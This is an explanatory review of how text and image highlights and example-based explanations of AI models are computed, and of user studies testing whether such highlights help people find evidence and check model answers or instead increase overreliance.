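# How highlighting important words and image regions affects people's understanding of model explanations

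## What highlights and example-based explanations show, and how understanding is measured

Explainable AI is a field that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. A neural network turns its input (a film review, an X-ray, a question) into an output using millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell why it produced a given output by reading those numbers. Researchers therefore produce explanations afterwards. Some explanations mark the parts of the input that mattered, with coloured words, a warm-coloured patch on a photograph or a shaded stretch of a chart. Others show earlier cases that either resemble the current one or shaped the model in training.

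In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review the evidence from user studies of such explanations and note that the results are mixed. Some of the disagreement arises because "highlight" can refer to marks with quite different origins, and "understanding" to abilities that do not always go together.

A *feature attribution* gives each part of an input (a word, a region of pixels, a point in a time series) a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. A *highlight* is a visible mark that presents part of a text, image or chart as important to that output. A *saliency map* is a feature attribution drawn over the whole input in shades of colour. The distinction between the score and the mark matters because anyone can add a highlight without calculating a score.

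### A feature attribution worked by hand

The simplest method is leave-one-out, which scores a word by deleting it, running the model again, and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. Suppose a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative gives "Slow start but wonderful ending" a 0.80 probability of being positive. Each word's score is 0.80 minus the probability for the review without that word. All the numbers below are illustrative.

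| Word deleted | Text the model then receives | Probability of "positive" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | slow start but wonderful ending | 0.80 | |
| slow | start but wonderful ending | 0.91 | −0.11 |
| start | slow but wonderful ending | 0.79 | +0.01 |
| but | slow start wonderful ending | 0.72 | +0.08 |
| wonderful | slow start but ending | 0.22 | +0.58 |
| ending | slow start but wonderful | 0.77 | +0.03 |

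In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018), a word gets a positive score when removing it lowers the model's confidence. "Slow" gets a negative score because the model is more confident that the review is positive without it. *AISA* (2026), a safety tool for highway construction, still uses this old method on written narratives and treats a score near zero as a sign that the prediction did not depend on the word. That interpretation is usually fair, but it can fail. If the review had ended "wonderful, superb ending", deleting either adjective would leave the other, so both might score close to zero even though together they determine the prediction.

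To turn the scores into colour, a program can divide each one by the largest, 0.58, and use the result as the strength of the shade. "Wonderful" then appears at full strength, "but" at 14%, "ending" at 5% and "start" at 2%, while "slow" appears at 19% in a second colour. Designers can make other choices. Using one colour regardless of sign would make "slow" look like mild support for a positive verdict, and a cut-off at 25% would leave only "wonderful" highlighted. Designers also put outlines or boxes around important objects in images, and they usually choose bar charts for tables of data, according to the survey of visual forms in *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021).

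Occlusion applies leave-one-out to images. The program slides a grey patch across the picture and records how the output changes at each position. The other common methods compute their scores differently, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe them in a shared notation in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

- Gradient methods skip the deletions and calculate how steeply the output would change if each pixel, or each number that represents a word, moved slightly.
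- LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a simple weighted sum to the results, and takes the weights as scores.
- SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players, so that a feature's score is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could join the input.
- Class activation maps, such as Grad-CAM, colour the regions where an inner layer of an image network responded in favour of a particular class; the layer is coarse, so the result looks like a soft blob.

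These methods can disagree even when none of them contains a mistake. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, so the output is also 1. Integrated Gradients, a gradient method that adds up slopes along a path from a reference input to the real one, gives each input a score of one half if the reference is (0, 0). If the reference is (1, 0), the first input scores 0 and the second scores 1, because only the second changes along the path. Leave-one-out gives each input a score of 1, because setting either one to zero makes the output zero, so the scores add up to twice the output.

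The same thing happens with real models. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction (cited in Sarpong and Commey). Every method needs some assumption about what it means for a feature to be absent, so a heatmap is incomplete unless that assumption is stated with it.

This is why researchers ask about *faithfulness* (also called correctness or fidelity), meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. There are two main ways to estimate it. One is to remove the top-scoring parts of the input and check whether the output changes, which somewhat favours explanation methods that also work by removal. The other is to create artificial data with a known cause and measure how well the highlighted region overlaps with that cause. Baer and colleagues point out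 that the two can give opposite results for the same explanation.

How sensible an explanation looks cannot replace either test. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that guided backpropagation, a gradient method, produced much the same picture after they replaced the network's parameters with random values. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the explanations closest to human annotations may not be the most faithful.

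### Explaining by example

An *example-based explanation* shows training cases that resemble the case being explained or influenced the model's prediction for it. Jin and colleagues distinguish several forms. A similar example shares features with the new case, regardless of the model's prediction. A typical example, or prototype, represents a predicted class. For diabetes, this might be a patient with the classic signs. A counterfactual example shares most features with the new case but received a different prediction.

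Similarity and influence are easy to confuse. A nearest-neighbour search converts every case into a list of numbers and retrieves the ones closest to the new case. Influence methods instead estimate how the model's output would have changed if a training case had been missing or had counted for more. A document can closely resemble a prompt and still have had hardly any effect on the model. The interface in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) shows token heatmaps beside related documents from the training data of the language model OLMo. It labels the document feature "Influence Tracing", but the underlying search measures similarity.

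Even with a good influence estimate, someone must choose which examples to show, because the estimate ranks the whole training set and a person will read perhaps five documents. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, studied selections of 1 to 25 examples from about 86,600. The highest-ranked examples tend to include outliers that rank high for almost any output, and several that repeat nearly the same information. The study measured relevance by how well the chosen examples together reproduce the training signal of the case being explained. Common selection rules often did worse on this measure than picking at random. The study did not test whether the selections improved people's understanding.

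An example-based explanation also doesn't show which part of the example mattered, a gap that highlights could fill. Suppose a model labels a photograph "zebra" and the explanation is a training photograph of a zebra on grassland. The stripes may have mattered, or the animal's outline, or the grass. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, describe both this problem and the limits of highlighting only the new photograph, which doesn't show where the model learned about stripes. With text, readers have to go through entire training examples by hand, which *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) gives as a reason for marking the influential words inside them.

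People notice this gap when they have to use examples. Jin and colleagues interviewed 32 adults without technical training, recruited around Vancouver in 2019, and gave them paper mock-ups of explanations for four tasks, from estimating a house price to recognising a bird. Participants understood similar examples immediately, but had to find the matching features themselves. One, working on the diabetes task, asked for a side-by-side table with the important features highlighted. These reactions to mock-ups show what people want, but not whether they would do better with it. A *highlighted example* is an example-based explanation with the relevant part marked, often in the new case as well. Such combinations were still rare for image models in 2023, according to *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023). One later method, by Bacha and George, links a prediction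 to regions of training images.

### Where the marks come from

Identical highlights can mean different things, depending on who or what chose the words. In experiments, an attribution method computes the highlights from the model, a language model writes them into its own answer, or an experimenter places them.

Computed highlights show how a model's output responds to changes in the input, given the method's assumptions, but not whether the marked words are good evidence. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, applied leave-one-out to language models as they reasoned step by step, deleting one earlier word at a time and comparing the model's predictions for the next word. In one case, deleting an earlier "and" lowered the probability of the most likely next word, "complete", from 14.4% to 8.5%, so "significant", steady at 12.1%,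 became the most likely. A faithful highlight would have to mark "and", which is useless to someone checking the facts. When a language model is given a document to answer from, it may draw on the document or on what it learned in training, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* finds that current highlighting methods do not reliably reveal which.

Model-written highlights are part of the model's output. In the simplest version, a prompt asks the model to list the input words that mattered to its prediction. The list resembles a feature attribution, but it is produced without calculating any word's influence. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) tests such lists by removing the listed words and checking whether the prediction changes. In another version, used in *HoT* by Nguyen, Bolton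 and colleagues (2025), the model tags key facts in the question and the matching phrases in its answer. In their hand-tagged demonstrations, a phrase was tagged if the question became unanswerable without it. Unlike the removal test, this leave-one-out principle applies only to the question and doesn't measure the model.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether models can report which words influence their output. They took words whose removal had changed the predicted next word and asked the same model whether removing them would change it. Across three benchmarks, two Qwen models wrongly answered no for 31% to 80% of these words, and two Gemma models for 11% to 46%. Human annotators reviewed 150 of the words that one Qwen model had dismissed and judged 87% of them superfluous to the reasoning. So the model's answers were fairly close to what a person would call relevant, but a poor guide to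 what had changed its output. Some of the influence was slight, as the near-tie between "complete" and "significant" suggests. Still, a model-written highlight is best read as pointing to content relevant to the answer. It may be very useful for checking the answer but weak evidence of how the model computed it.

Only experimenter-set highlights let researchers know exactly how wrong a highlight is, because nobody knows the true explanation for a real model's decision. Baer and colleagues simulated both the data and the AI. Their 200 participants saw time-series charts with a highlighted stretch that overlapped with the true cause of the classification by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Because the groups differed only in this overlap, differences in their performance can be attributed to the highlights. Experimenters can also use a *placebo explanation*, a highlight that looks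 real but carries no information about the model, to control for the effect of colour alone. Such experiments cannot establish whether any attribution method, applied to any real model, produces highlights of the quality the experimenter chose.

### Measuring understanding

The most direct test of whether people understand a model is to have them predict its output. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and predicts what the model will output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input, the output and an explanation, and predicts the output for an altered version of the input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests with 32 undergraduates and two small classifiers, one that classified film reviews by sentiment and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

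In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. The change in accuracy between the two rounds measures the effect of the explanations. The test cases came without explanations because many explanations reveal the model's output. A LIME display, for example, includes the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal also balanced the test cases between those the model got right and those it got wrong. Otherwise, if a model is right 90% of the time, someone who ignores it but knows the true answers will predict its output correctly 90% of the time. With these controls, LIME raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the income data and by 1 point, well within the noise, on the film reviews.

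An explanation that helps someone predict a model's answers does not necessarily reveal much about that model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared computed attributions, put into plain sentences, with rationales that the models wrote themselves. The predictor was another language model, GPT-5-mini, so the results don't directly measure human understanding. It had to predict how three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters would answer a second question about the same passage. Naming the single most influential sentence raised exact-match accuracy by 10 to 17 points, while naming influential words had almost no effect. Step-by-step reasoning gave the largest gains, 18 to 24 points. Llama-3's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama-3's own answers, and by an average of 18 points when it predicted the other models' answers. Much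 of the gain therefore came from information about the passage, which would help anyone answer the question, and only the rest was specific to the model.

*Verification* is a more practical test, in which the person judges whether an output is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people do this, and that most tasks do not allow it easily. A reader with a question about a document can check whether a highlighted sentence supports the answer, but a highlighted patch on a scan does not help someone who cannot read scans. Verification does not require insight into the model, so a highlight can help people verify an output without helping them in forward simulation.

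Other studies measure accuracy on a real task, where the person sees the model's advice and makes the final decision. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a common shortcut of checking only whether the person and AI together do better than the person alone. A single accuracy figure leaves out too much, both when people verify answers and when they make decisions. Suppose readers judge 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

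| Readers | Accept right answers (of 80) | Reject wrong answers (of 20) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without highlights | 68 (85%) | 12 (60%) | 80% |
| With highlights | 76 (95%) | 4 (20%) | 80% |
| Accepting everything | 80 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 80% |

The highlights don't change overall accuracy, but they double *overreliance*, the share of wrong answers that people accept, from 40% to 80%. They also reduce the share of right answers that people reject from 15% to 5%. The last row shows the results for someone who has stopped reading. Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the same behaviour would give an accuracy of 72.5% without highlights and 57.5% with them, and an experimenter would report that highlights do harm.

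Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, also argue against using agreement with the AI as a measure, since agreement goes up whether the AI is right or wrong. They found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, but no consensus on which metrics to use. These differences matter when comparing results. For instance, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) has participants decide before seeing the AI's advice and looks only at cases where their decision differs from the AI's. It counts overreliance when they then switch to a wrong prediction. This excludes people who had already made the same mistake on their own, whereas a study that only records acceptance would include them.

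Time taken has a similar weakness, because the reader who accepts every answer is also the fastest. Saving time is an improvement only if readers still catch wrong answers at least as often.

Asking people how well they understood, or how good the explanation was, is the easiest way to measure understanding but the least dependable. Hase and Bansal found that ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped in counterfactual simulation. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, ratings did correlate with forward simulation accuracy, but only in the group whose highlights were fully correct, and people outside the laboratory seldom know whether theirs are.

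## The view that highlights help readers find the evidence

The most favourable view of highlighting starts from the time readers spend searching for evidence. The abstract of a research paper may run to 2,000 characters, and someone who only wants to know whether the study included people over 60 needs perhaps one phrase of it. Without highlighting, they read until they find that phrase, or to the end if it isn't there. If the right phrase is highlighted, they can find it without reading most of the abstract.

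Suppose that finding the evidence takes 30 seconds without highlights and checking a highlight takes 5. A reader with a correct highlight finishes in 5 seconds, while a reader who sees that the highlight is wrong and then searches unaided takes 35. If half the highlights are right, the average is 20 seconds, and highlights save time on average as long as more than one in six is right. But this assumes that readers notice the wrong ones. A reader who trusts a wrong highlight also finishes in 5 seconds but gets the wrong answer, so bad highlights may cause errors without slowing readers down.

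### Highlights in a classification task

Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, tested whether highlights speed up the search for evidence when readers have no model's answer to accept or reject. Crowdsourcing workers read a text and answered one of three questions about it: whether a paper described a study of older adults, whether a paper described technology for online social interaction, or whether an Amazon review was about a book. Other workers had made the highlights by marking the reasons for their own answers. Two researchers then judged which highlights would help someone answer correctly.

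In the main experiment, 1,337 workers gave 14,085 judgments. One group saw no highlights. Four groups saw useful highlights on 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents and unhelpful ones on the rest. A sixth group saw everyone's highlights merged, with darker shading on words that more people had marked.

| Question | Median time without highlights | Fastest group with highlights | Median accuracy without highlights | Median accuracy, all highlights useful |
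|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older adults? | 12.75 s | 12.41 s (merged) | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Social technology? | 32.52 s | 18.51 s (0% useful) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Book review? | 15.62 s | 9.45 s (100% useful) | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Useful highlights made workers significantly faster on two of the three questions. On the older-adults question there was little time to save, probably because people can scan for "aged 60 and older" without help. Accuracy did not improve significantly on any question, including the one in the first row, where the difference was 11 points.

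Bad highlights made people's judgments worse. On the book reviews, the group with 33% useful highlights was significantly less accurate than every other group. On the social-technology question, Ramírez and colleagues also calculated F1, a score from 0 to 1 that drops when people miss relevant papers or include irrelevant ones. F1 was 0.72 without highlights and 0.73 to 0.74 on documents with good highlights. On documents with misleading highlights, it fell to between 0.18 and 0.55, depending on the group. The size of the drop is uncertain because F1 also depends on how many relevant papers each subset of documents contains.

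The second row of the table is hard to reconcile with the search argument, because the fastest group had no useful highlights. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that these workers learned to ignore the marks and looked elsewhere. That would explain why they were no slower than the group without highlights, but not why their median time was 14 seconds shorter. Another possibility is that any highlighting encourages people to read less, which is consistent with this group being significantly less accurate than the group with only useful highlights. If so, people with useful highlights are also faster partly because they read less, and the experiment cannot separate this from finding the evidence sooner.

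A second experiment, with 255 workers, used only long abstracts and the social-technology question, with useful highlights on 83% of the documents. Highlights cut the median time by 44%, from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds, when each page held six abstracts, and by 34% when the task had twelve pages. Median accuracy stayed at 0.67. With six abstracts per page, 41% of the workers who saw highlights took on the task, compared with 23% of those who did not, so the group without highlights may have contained more committed people.

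Ramírez and colleagues then tested machine-made highlights in place of the human ones, with 1,035 workers. Two summarisation programs and a question-answering version of BERT, a language model from 2018, produced useful highlights for between 18% and 62% of documents, depending on the program and the question. None of them improved accuracy. Those rates are from 2019, and current models are far better at finding a relevant passage. One failure had less to do with the models' ability, because BERT looked for a supporting passage even when the paper was unrelated to the question, and so marked something misleading. When the right answer is "no", there may be no phrase to mark, so a highlighter needs to be able to mark nothing or mark what the paper is about instead.

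### Marked passages in reading research

Psychologists studied highlighting in textbooks long before anyone used it to explain a model. In 1974 Fowler and Barker had undergraduates study magazine articles for an hour and tested them a week later. Some students read clean copies, some highlighted as they read, and some received copies that other students had highlighted. Neither highlighting group scored higher overall than the clean-copy group. Students did better on questions about marked passages and slightly worse on questions about unmarked ones, so the highlighting shifted their attention without increasing it.

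Later results are more favourable to highlights chosen by an expert. *Highlighting and highlighted information in text comprehension and learning from digital reading* (Mason, Ronconi and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Ponce and colleagues, which found that highlights provided by an instructor improved both memory and comprehension. Nearly all of the studies in that meta-analysis used paper. When Mason and colleagues had 170 university students read on a screen, the provided highlights had no overall effect. Only students who scored higher on a test of resisting quick, intuitive answers benefited, and only in literal comprehension. Inappropriate highlighting can also impair comprehension, as Gier, Kreiner and Natz-Gonzalez found in 2009 (cited by Ramírez and colleagues).

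Most of these experiments measured what students remembered when they no longer had the text, but someone checking a model's answer usually has the document open. For that person, the loss on unmarked passages matters only if those passages contain the evidence, so the source of the highlights is important.

### Pointing to the relevant part of an example

Finding the evidence is harder when the explanation is an example, because the reader may not know what to look for, as with the zebra photograph. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, point out that a system retrieves the most similar past case using domain knowledge that the user may lack. An expert might guess where the match lies, but an expert needs the explanation less. By this argument, an example needs a highlight to count as an explanation. Yang and colleagues (2021) and Kenny and colleagues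 (2023) tested highlighted examples on people.

In the user study in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, practitioners tried to identify artifacts that researchers had planted in film reviews. Artifacts are false cues that a model can pick up in place of real evidence. Participants who saw only the influential training reviews mostly gave up early, because they had to work out for themselves why a long review counted as influential. Those who also saw which features of the reviews mattered spent the most time on the task and ran the model most often. Highlights therefore don't always save time, but here they gave participants something to investigate.

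Some recent tools put marks inside the training documents of language models. Researchers have computed influence token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) for display since at least 2023, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, give a clear example of how this works. They trained two small language models from scratch, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on literary texts. To explain a sentence that a model has generated, their method goes through these steps:

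1. Make two copies of the model. Train one slightly towards the generated sentence and the other slightly away from it.
2. Run both copies over every training document, and rank the documents by how much the two copies differ in the probability they give to the text.
3. Within a top-ranked document, score each token by the same difference, |log p₁ − log p₂|, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two copies give to that token.
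4. Highlight the tokens with the highest scores.

If the copies gave "Rome" probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, for instance, its score would be 0.41. If they gave "the" probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49, its score would be 0.02. The method assumes that influence is roughly symmetrical, meaning that if learning the sentence changes how well the model predicts a document, learning the document probably helped the model produce the sentence.

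The Wikipedia model, given the prompt "Ancient Rome.", described a civilisation "centered on the city of Rome". The method retrieved an article containing the same phrase and highlighted the phrase, so a reader can easily see why the article was retrieved. An ordinary text search could also have found it. The connection is less obvious in the literary model's example. The model continued a battlefield scene from a novel, and the method retrieved another passage from the same book, highlighting several instances of "I" along with "flag", "fires" and "bullets". These words suggest a first-person war story, but the reader has to infer that.

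Berdoz and colleagues tested their document ranking by removing the top-ranked documents from the literary training set and retraining, which made the generated sentences less likely. They did not run this test on the marked tokens and acknowledge that the causal role of those tokens is not established. They also did not test the marks on readers, so the Rome example only illustrates how a highlight might help.

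Other tools use token scores and highlights differently. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* ranks documents by adding up only their highest token scores, because an algorithm, like a person, can miss a relevant sentence in a long document. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a chunk of the model's output is highlighted, and the tool lists the most similar training chunks with their web addresses so that people can inspect the sources. The paper describes the similarity search as a proxy for influence.

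*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* tested its tool with 18 computer science undergraduates. The heatmap over the prompt received the study's lowest median rating for ease of use, 3 out of 5. Participants still answered almost all the comprehension questions correctly, but they had AI-written explanations next to the charts, so their scores are weak evidence that the highlighting itself helped.

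### Highlights as a way to check the answer

Finding a passage faster is useful only if the passage helps with the decision. Fok and Daniel Weld base their argument about verification on this point, and their clearest example is a maze. An AI says there is a route from the entrance to the exit, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person can either solve the maze alone or trust the AI. If the AI highlights a route, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Computer science has many problems of this kind, in which finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick.

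The potential gain is large. Suppose people could check perfectly, accepting every right answer and solving the problem themselves whenever the AI was wrong. If the AI is right with probability *a* and the person alone with probability *h*, together they are right with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*. In Fok and Weld's example, a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right only 10% of the time reach 82% together. If both were right 80% of the time, the formula would give 96%. Real gains would probably be smaller, since the problems the AI gets wrong are often harder for people too, but perfect checking would never make people less accurate than they are alone.

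Whether a text highlight allows this kind of check depends on the question. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If the AI had answered "Munich" and highlighted the sentence about his family moving there in 1880, the reader could see that the sentence did not support the answer. Fok and Weld contrast this with a film review that opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive and may have driven the prediction, but the reader has to read the rest of the review to find out that the prediction is wrong.

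Even good highlights tend to be better for confirming a correct answer than for showing that an answer is wrong. If a highlighted route through a maze runs through a wall, the maze may still have an exit. Similarly, an answer may still be true when the highlighted sentence doesn't support it, so the reader has to go back to searching. Comparisons are even harder to check. Fok and Weld expect that a reader trying to find the nearest of three exits would get very little help from a highlighted path to one exit, but a lot from the shortest paths to all three.

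To support the theory, Fok and Weld list 29 combinations of study and task, and check whether people with AI explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone. They did in all five cases where Fok and Weld judge that the explanation allowed verification. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three, people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, after the results had been published. It is also weak evidence for highlights in particular. Of the five successes, only the maze study used a highlight, while the other four used explanations in words. All five entries with text highlights are among the other 24, on tasks such as spotting fake reviews and toxic comments.

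Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the reader can check the answer. The sentence about Ulm would be equally good evidence even if the model had memorised Einstein's birthplace and picked out the sentence afterwards.

### What the view predicts

If highlights work by leading people to evidence, they should help readers work faster, accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones. In the earlier example of 100 answers, readers with highlights accepted more of both, which would count against the view even if those readers were faster. The crowdsourcing experiments cannot settle this because the workers had no model's answer to judge. A direct test needs people to check right and wrong answers with and without highlights, as Nguyen and colleagues did with tagged facts.

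The verification argument also implies that highlights should save more time when the model's answer is right, because a good highlight lets the reader confirm the answer and stop. If the answer is wrong, the highlight can at best show that the support is missing, and a careful reader will then take longer. If people are equally quick with right and wrong answers, they are probably not using the highlights to check.

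## The view that highlights make readers accept the model's answer

Highlights may also make an answer look well supported, so that readers accept it more readily, whether it is right or wrong. They would then work faster, as the crowdsourcing workers did, but because they skipped checking the answer.

Highlights could make readers accept the model's answer in two ways. They usually show support for the answer and leave out the evidence against it, like the highlighted praise in the film review that ended by calling the film terrible, so a reader who looks only at the marks will see the answer confirmed. People may also take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which uninformative explanations raised trust in a recommender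 system nearly as much as real ones. Marking the evidence against the answer as well should help if one-sidedness is the main problem, but it would do little about trust that comes from the mere presence of marks.

### Willingness to accept and ability to judge

Readers who accept more right answers and more wrong ones may have only lowered their standard for accepting an answer, and may still be able to tell the two apart as well as before. A lower standard is dangerous where errors are serious, but a warning or a bigger penalty for mistakes could raise it again. A stricter standard will not restore understanding in readers who can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones.

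Psychologists separate the two with a measure from signal detection theory called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0.

In the earlier example of 100 answers, readers without highlights accepted 85% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.29. With highlights, they accepted 95% and 80%, and d′ fell to 0.80. If the highlights had only lowered readers' standard for accepting an answer, leaving d′ at 1.29, readers who accepted 95% of the right answers would have accepted 64% of the wrong ones. A lower standard could therefore explain the rise in overreliance from 40% to 64%, but the further rise to 80%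 means that readers also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Reviews judged with an equally accurate AI

Many early studies could not show whether explanations helped people or only persuaded them to accept the AI's answers, because the AI was more accurate than the participants. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight such studies. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with a model's help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. An explanation that only persuaded people to defer to that model more often would still have made them more accurate, and so would have looked helpful.

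Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as people. Each participant did one of three tasks: judging whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for 50 Amazon book reviews, or answering 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI, based on the language model RoBERTa, was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, unaided people scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT. Participants learned after each item whether they were right. On the review tasks, they could earn an extra bonus by exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not do by copying the AI.

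Some participants worked alone. Everyone else saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the review groups differed in what came with them:

- no explanation;
- highlights on the words that supported the AI's answer, chosen with LIME;
- highlights in two colours, one for words suggesting a positive review and one for words suggesting a negative review;
- "adaptive" highlights, which showed both colours when the AI's confidence was below its median of about 89% and only the supporting words otherwise;
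- adaptive highlights on phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand.

Participants read short written arguments instead of highlights on the LSAT questions, so the study tests highlighting only on the reviews. It recruited 1,626 crowdsourcing workers and ended up with about 100 in each condition.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate, and those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were 89% accurate. When the supporting words were also highlighted, accuracy was 88%, which was not significantly different. On all three tasks, no form of explanation did significantly better than showing the confidence alone, and the hand-picked phrases did no better than LIME's words.

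These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, showing only the support for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as expected if highlights persuade people to accept the answer. But on the book reviews, highlighting the supporting words made people 5% more accurate than the confidence-only group when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to discount the AI there because most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. In a sample of comments, 30% of participants on the book task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on beer and 11% on the LSAT.

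The results for wrong answers depend on very few items. The AI misclassified eight beer reviews and eight book reviews, and every participant saw the same ones, so having a hundred people per condition cannot make up for the small number of reviews. Bansal and colleagues also report significance tests only for overall accuracy. The finding on the beer reviews is plausible and fits their pilot study, but a different set of eight misclassified reviews might have given a different result, as the book reviews did.

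Even taken at face value, the beer result doesn't show that people's judgment got worse. Because the AI was right on 42 reviews and wrong on 8, a small rise in people's accuracy on the right answers offsets a much larger drop on the wrong ones. Suppose highlights raised acceptance of right answers from 95% to 96% and of wrong answers from 40% to 45%. People would have slightly lowered their standard for accepting an answer, but their overall accuracy would stay at 89%. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, would hardly change, going from 1.90 to 1.88.

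The adaptive highlights were meant to counter one-sidedness. They marked evidence for the other answer in seven of the eight reviews the AI got wrong, but also in 18 that it got right. People agreed with the AI less often on these 25 reviews than people who saw only the supporting words, yet overall accuracy didn't improve. If acceptance fell by ten percentage points on all 25 reviews, each person would avoid 0.7 errors on average but make 1.8 new ones. Highlighting the opposing evidence can therefore improve accuracy only if it helps people work out which answers are wrong.

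Participants' comments suggest that few used the highlights to check the AI's reasoning. Among those who mentioned using the explanations, 17% said they did this, while 27% in the beer task and 32% in the books task said the highlights helped them read faster.

### A stronger effect with written explanations

Prose explanations can be even more persuasive than highlights. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), crowdsourcing workers each judged 20 claims, half of them true, that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group of 16 workers saw only the claims, another group of 16 also saw ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and a third group of 16 saw a short paragraph in which ChatGPT (the 2023 model gpt-3.5-turbo) said whether the claim was true and why. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims.

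| What people saw | Agreed with ChatGPT when it was right | Agreed with ChatGPT when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 0.25 |
| Claim and Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 |
| Claim and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 |

The first two groups never saw ChatGPT's answer, so their figures measure how often their own verdicts happened to match it. The d′ values are rough because they come from group averages.

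People who read the explanations did worse than people with no help on the claims ChatGPT got wrong. But they were better than the unaided group at telling right answers from wrong ones, because their agreement with ChatGPT rose more when it was right than when it was wrong. The passages may have helped people do this even better, but groups of 16 are too small to establish that from a difference of 0.17. No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without the explanation, so some or all of the persuasion could have come from the verdict.

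Si and colleagues also found that people spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, which suggests that they weren't using the explanations to check the claims. When another group saw ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, overreliance fell, but overall accuracy was no better than with the passages. This supports the idea that one-sided explanations persuade people, but showing both sides also removed ChatGPT's verdict, and that alone could have reduced overreliance.

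### Data scientists and attribution charts

Professional training might protect people against this kind of persuasion. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company using charts of feature attributions to examine a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The exercise contained six common problems. In one, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced an odd spike in the chart for age.

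Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, and only four of the 11 questioned the spike. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One noticed that age 38 had the strongest positive influence, didn't know why, and decided that it made sense because the chart clearly showed it. Another took the explanation as a sign of competence, reasoning that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

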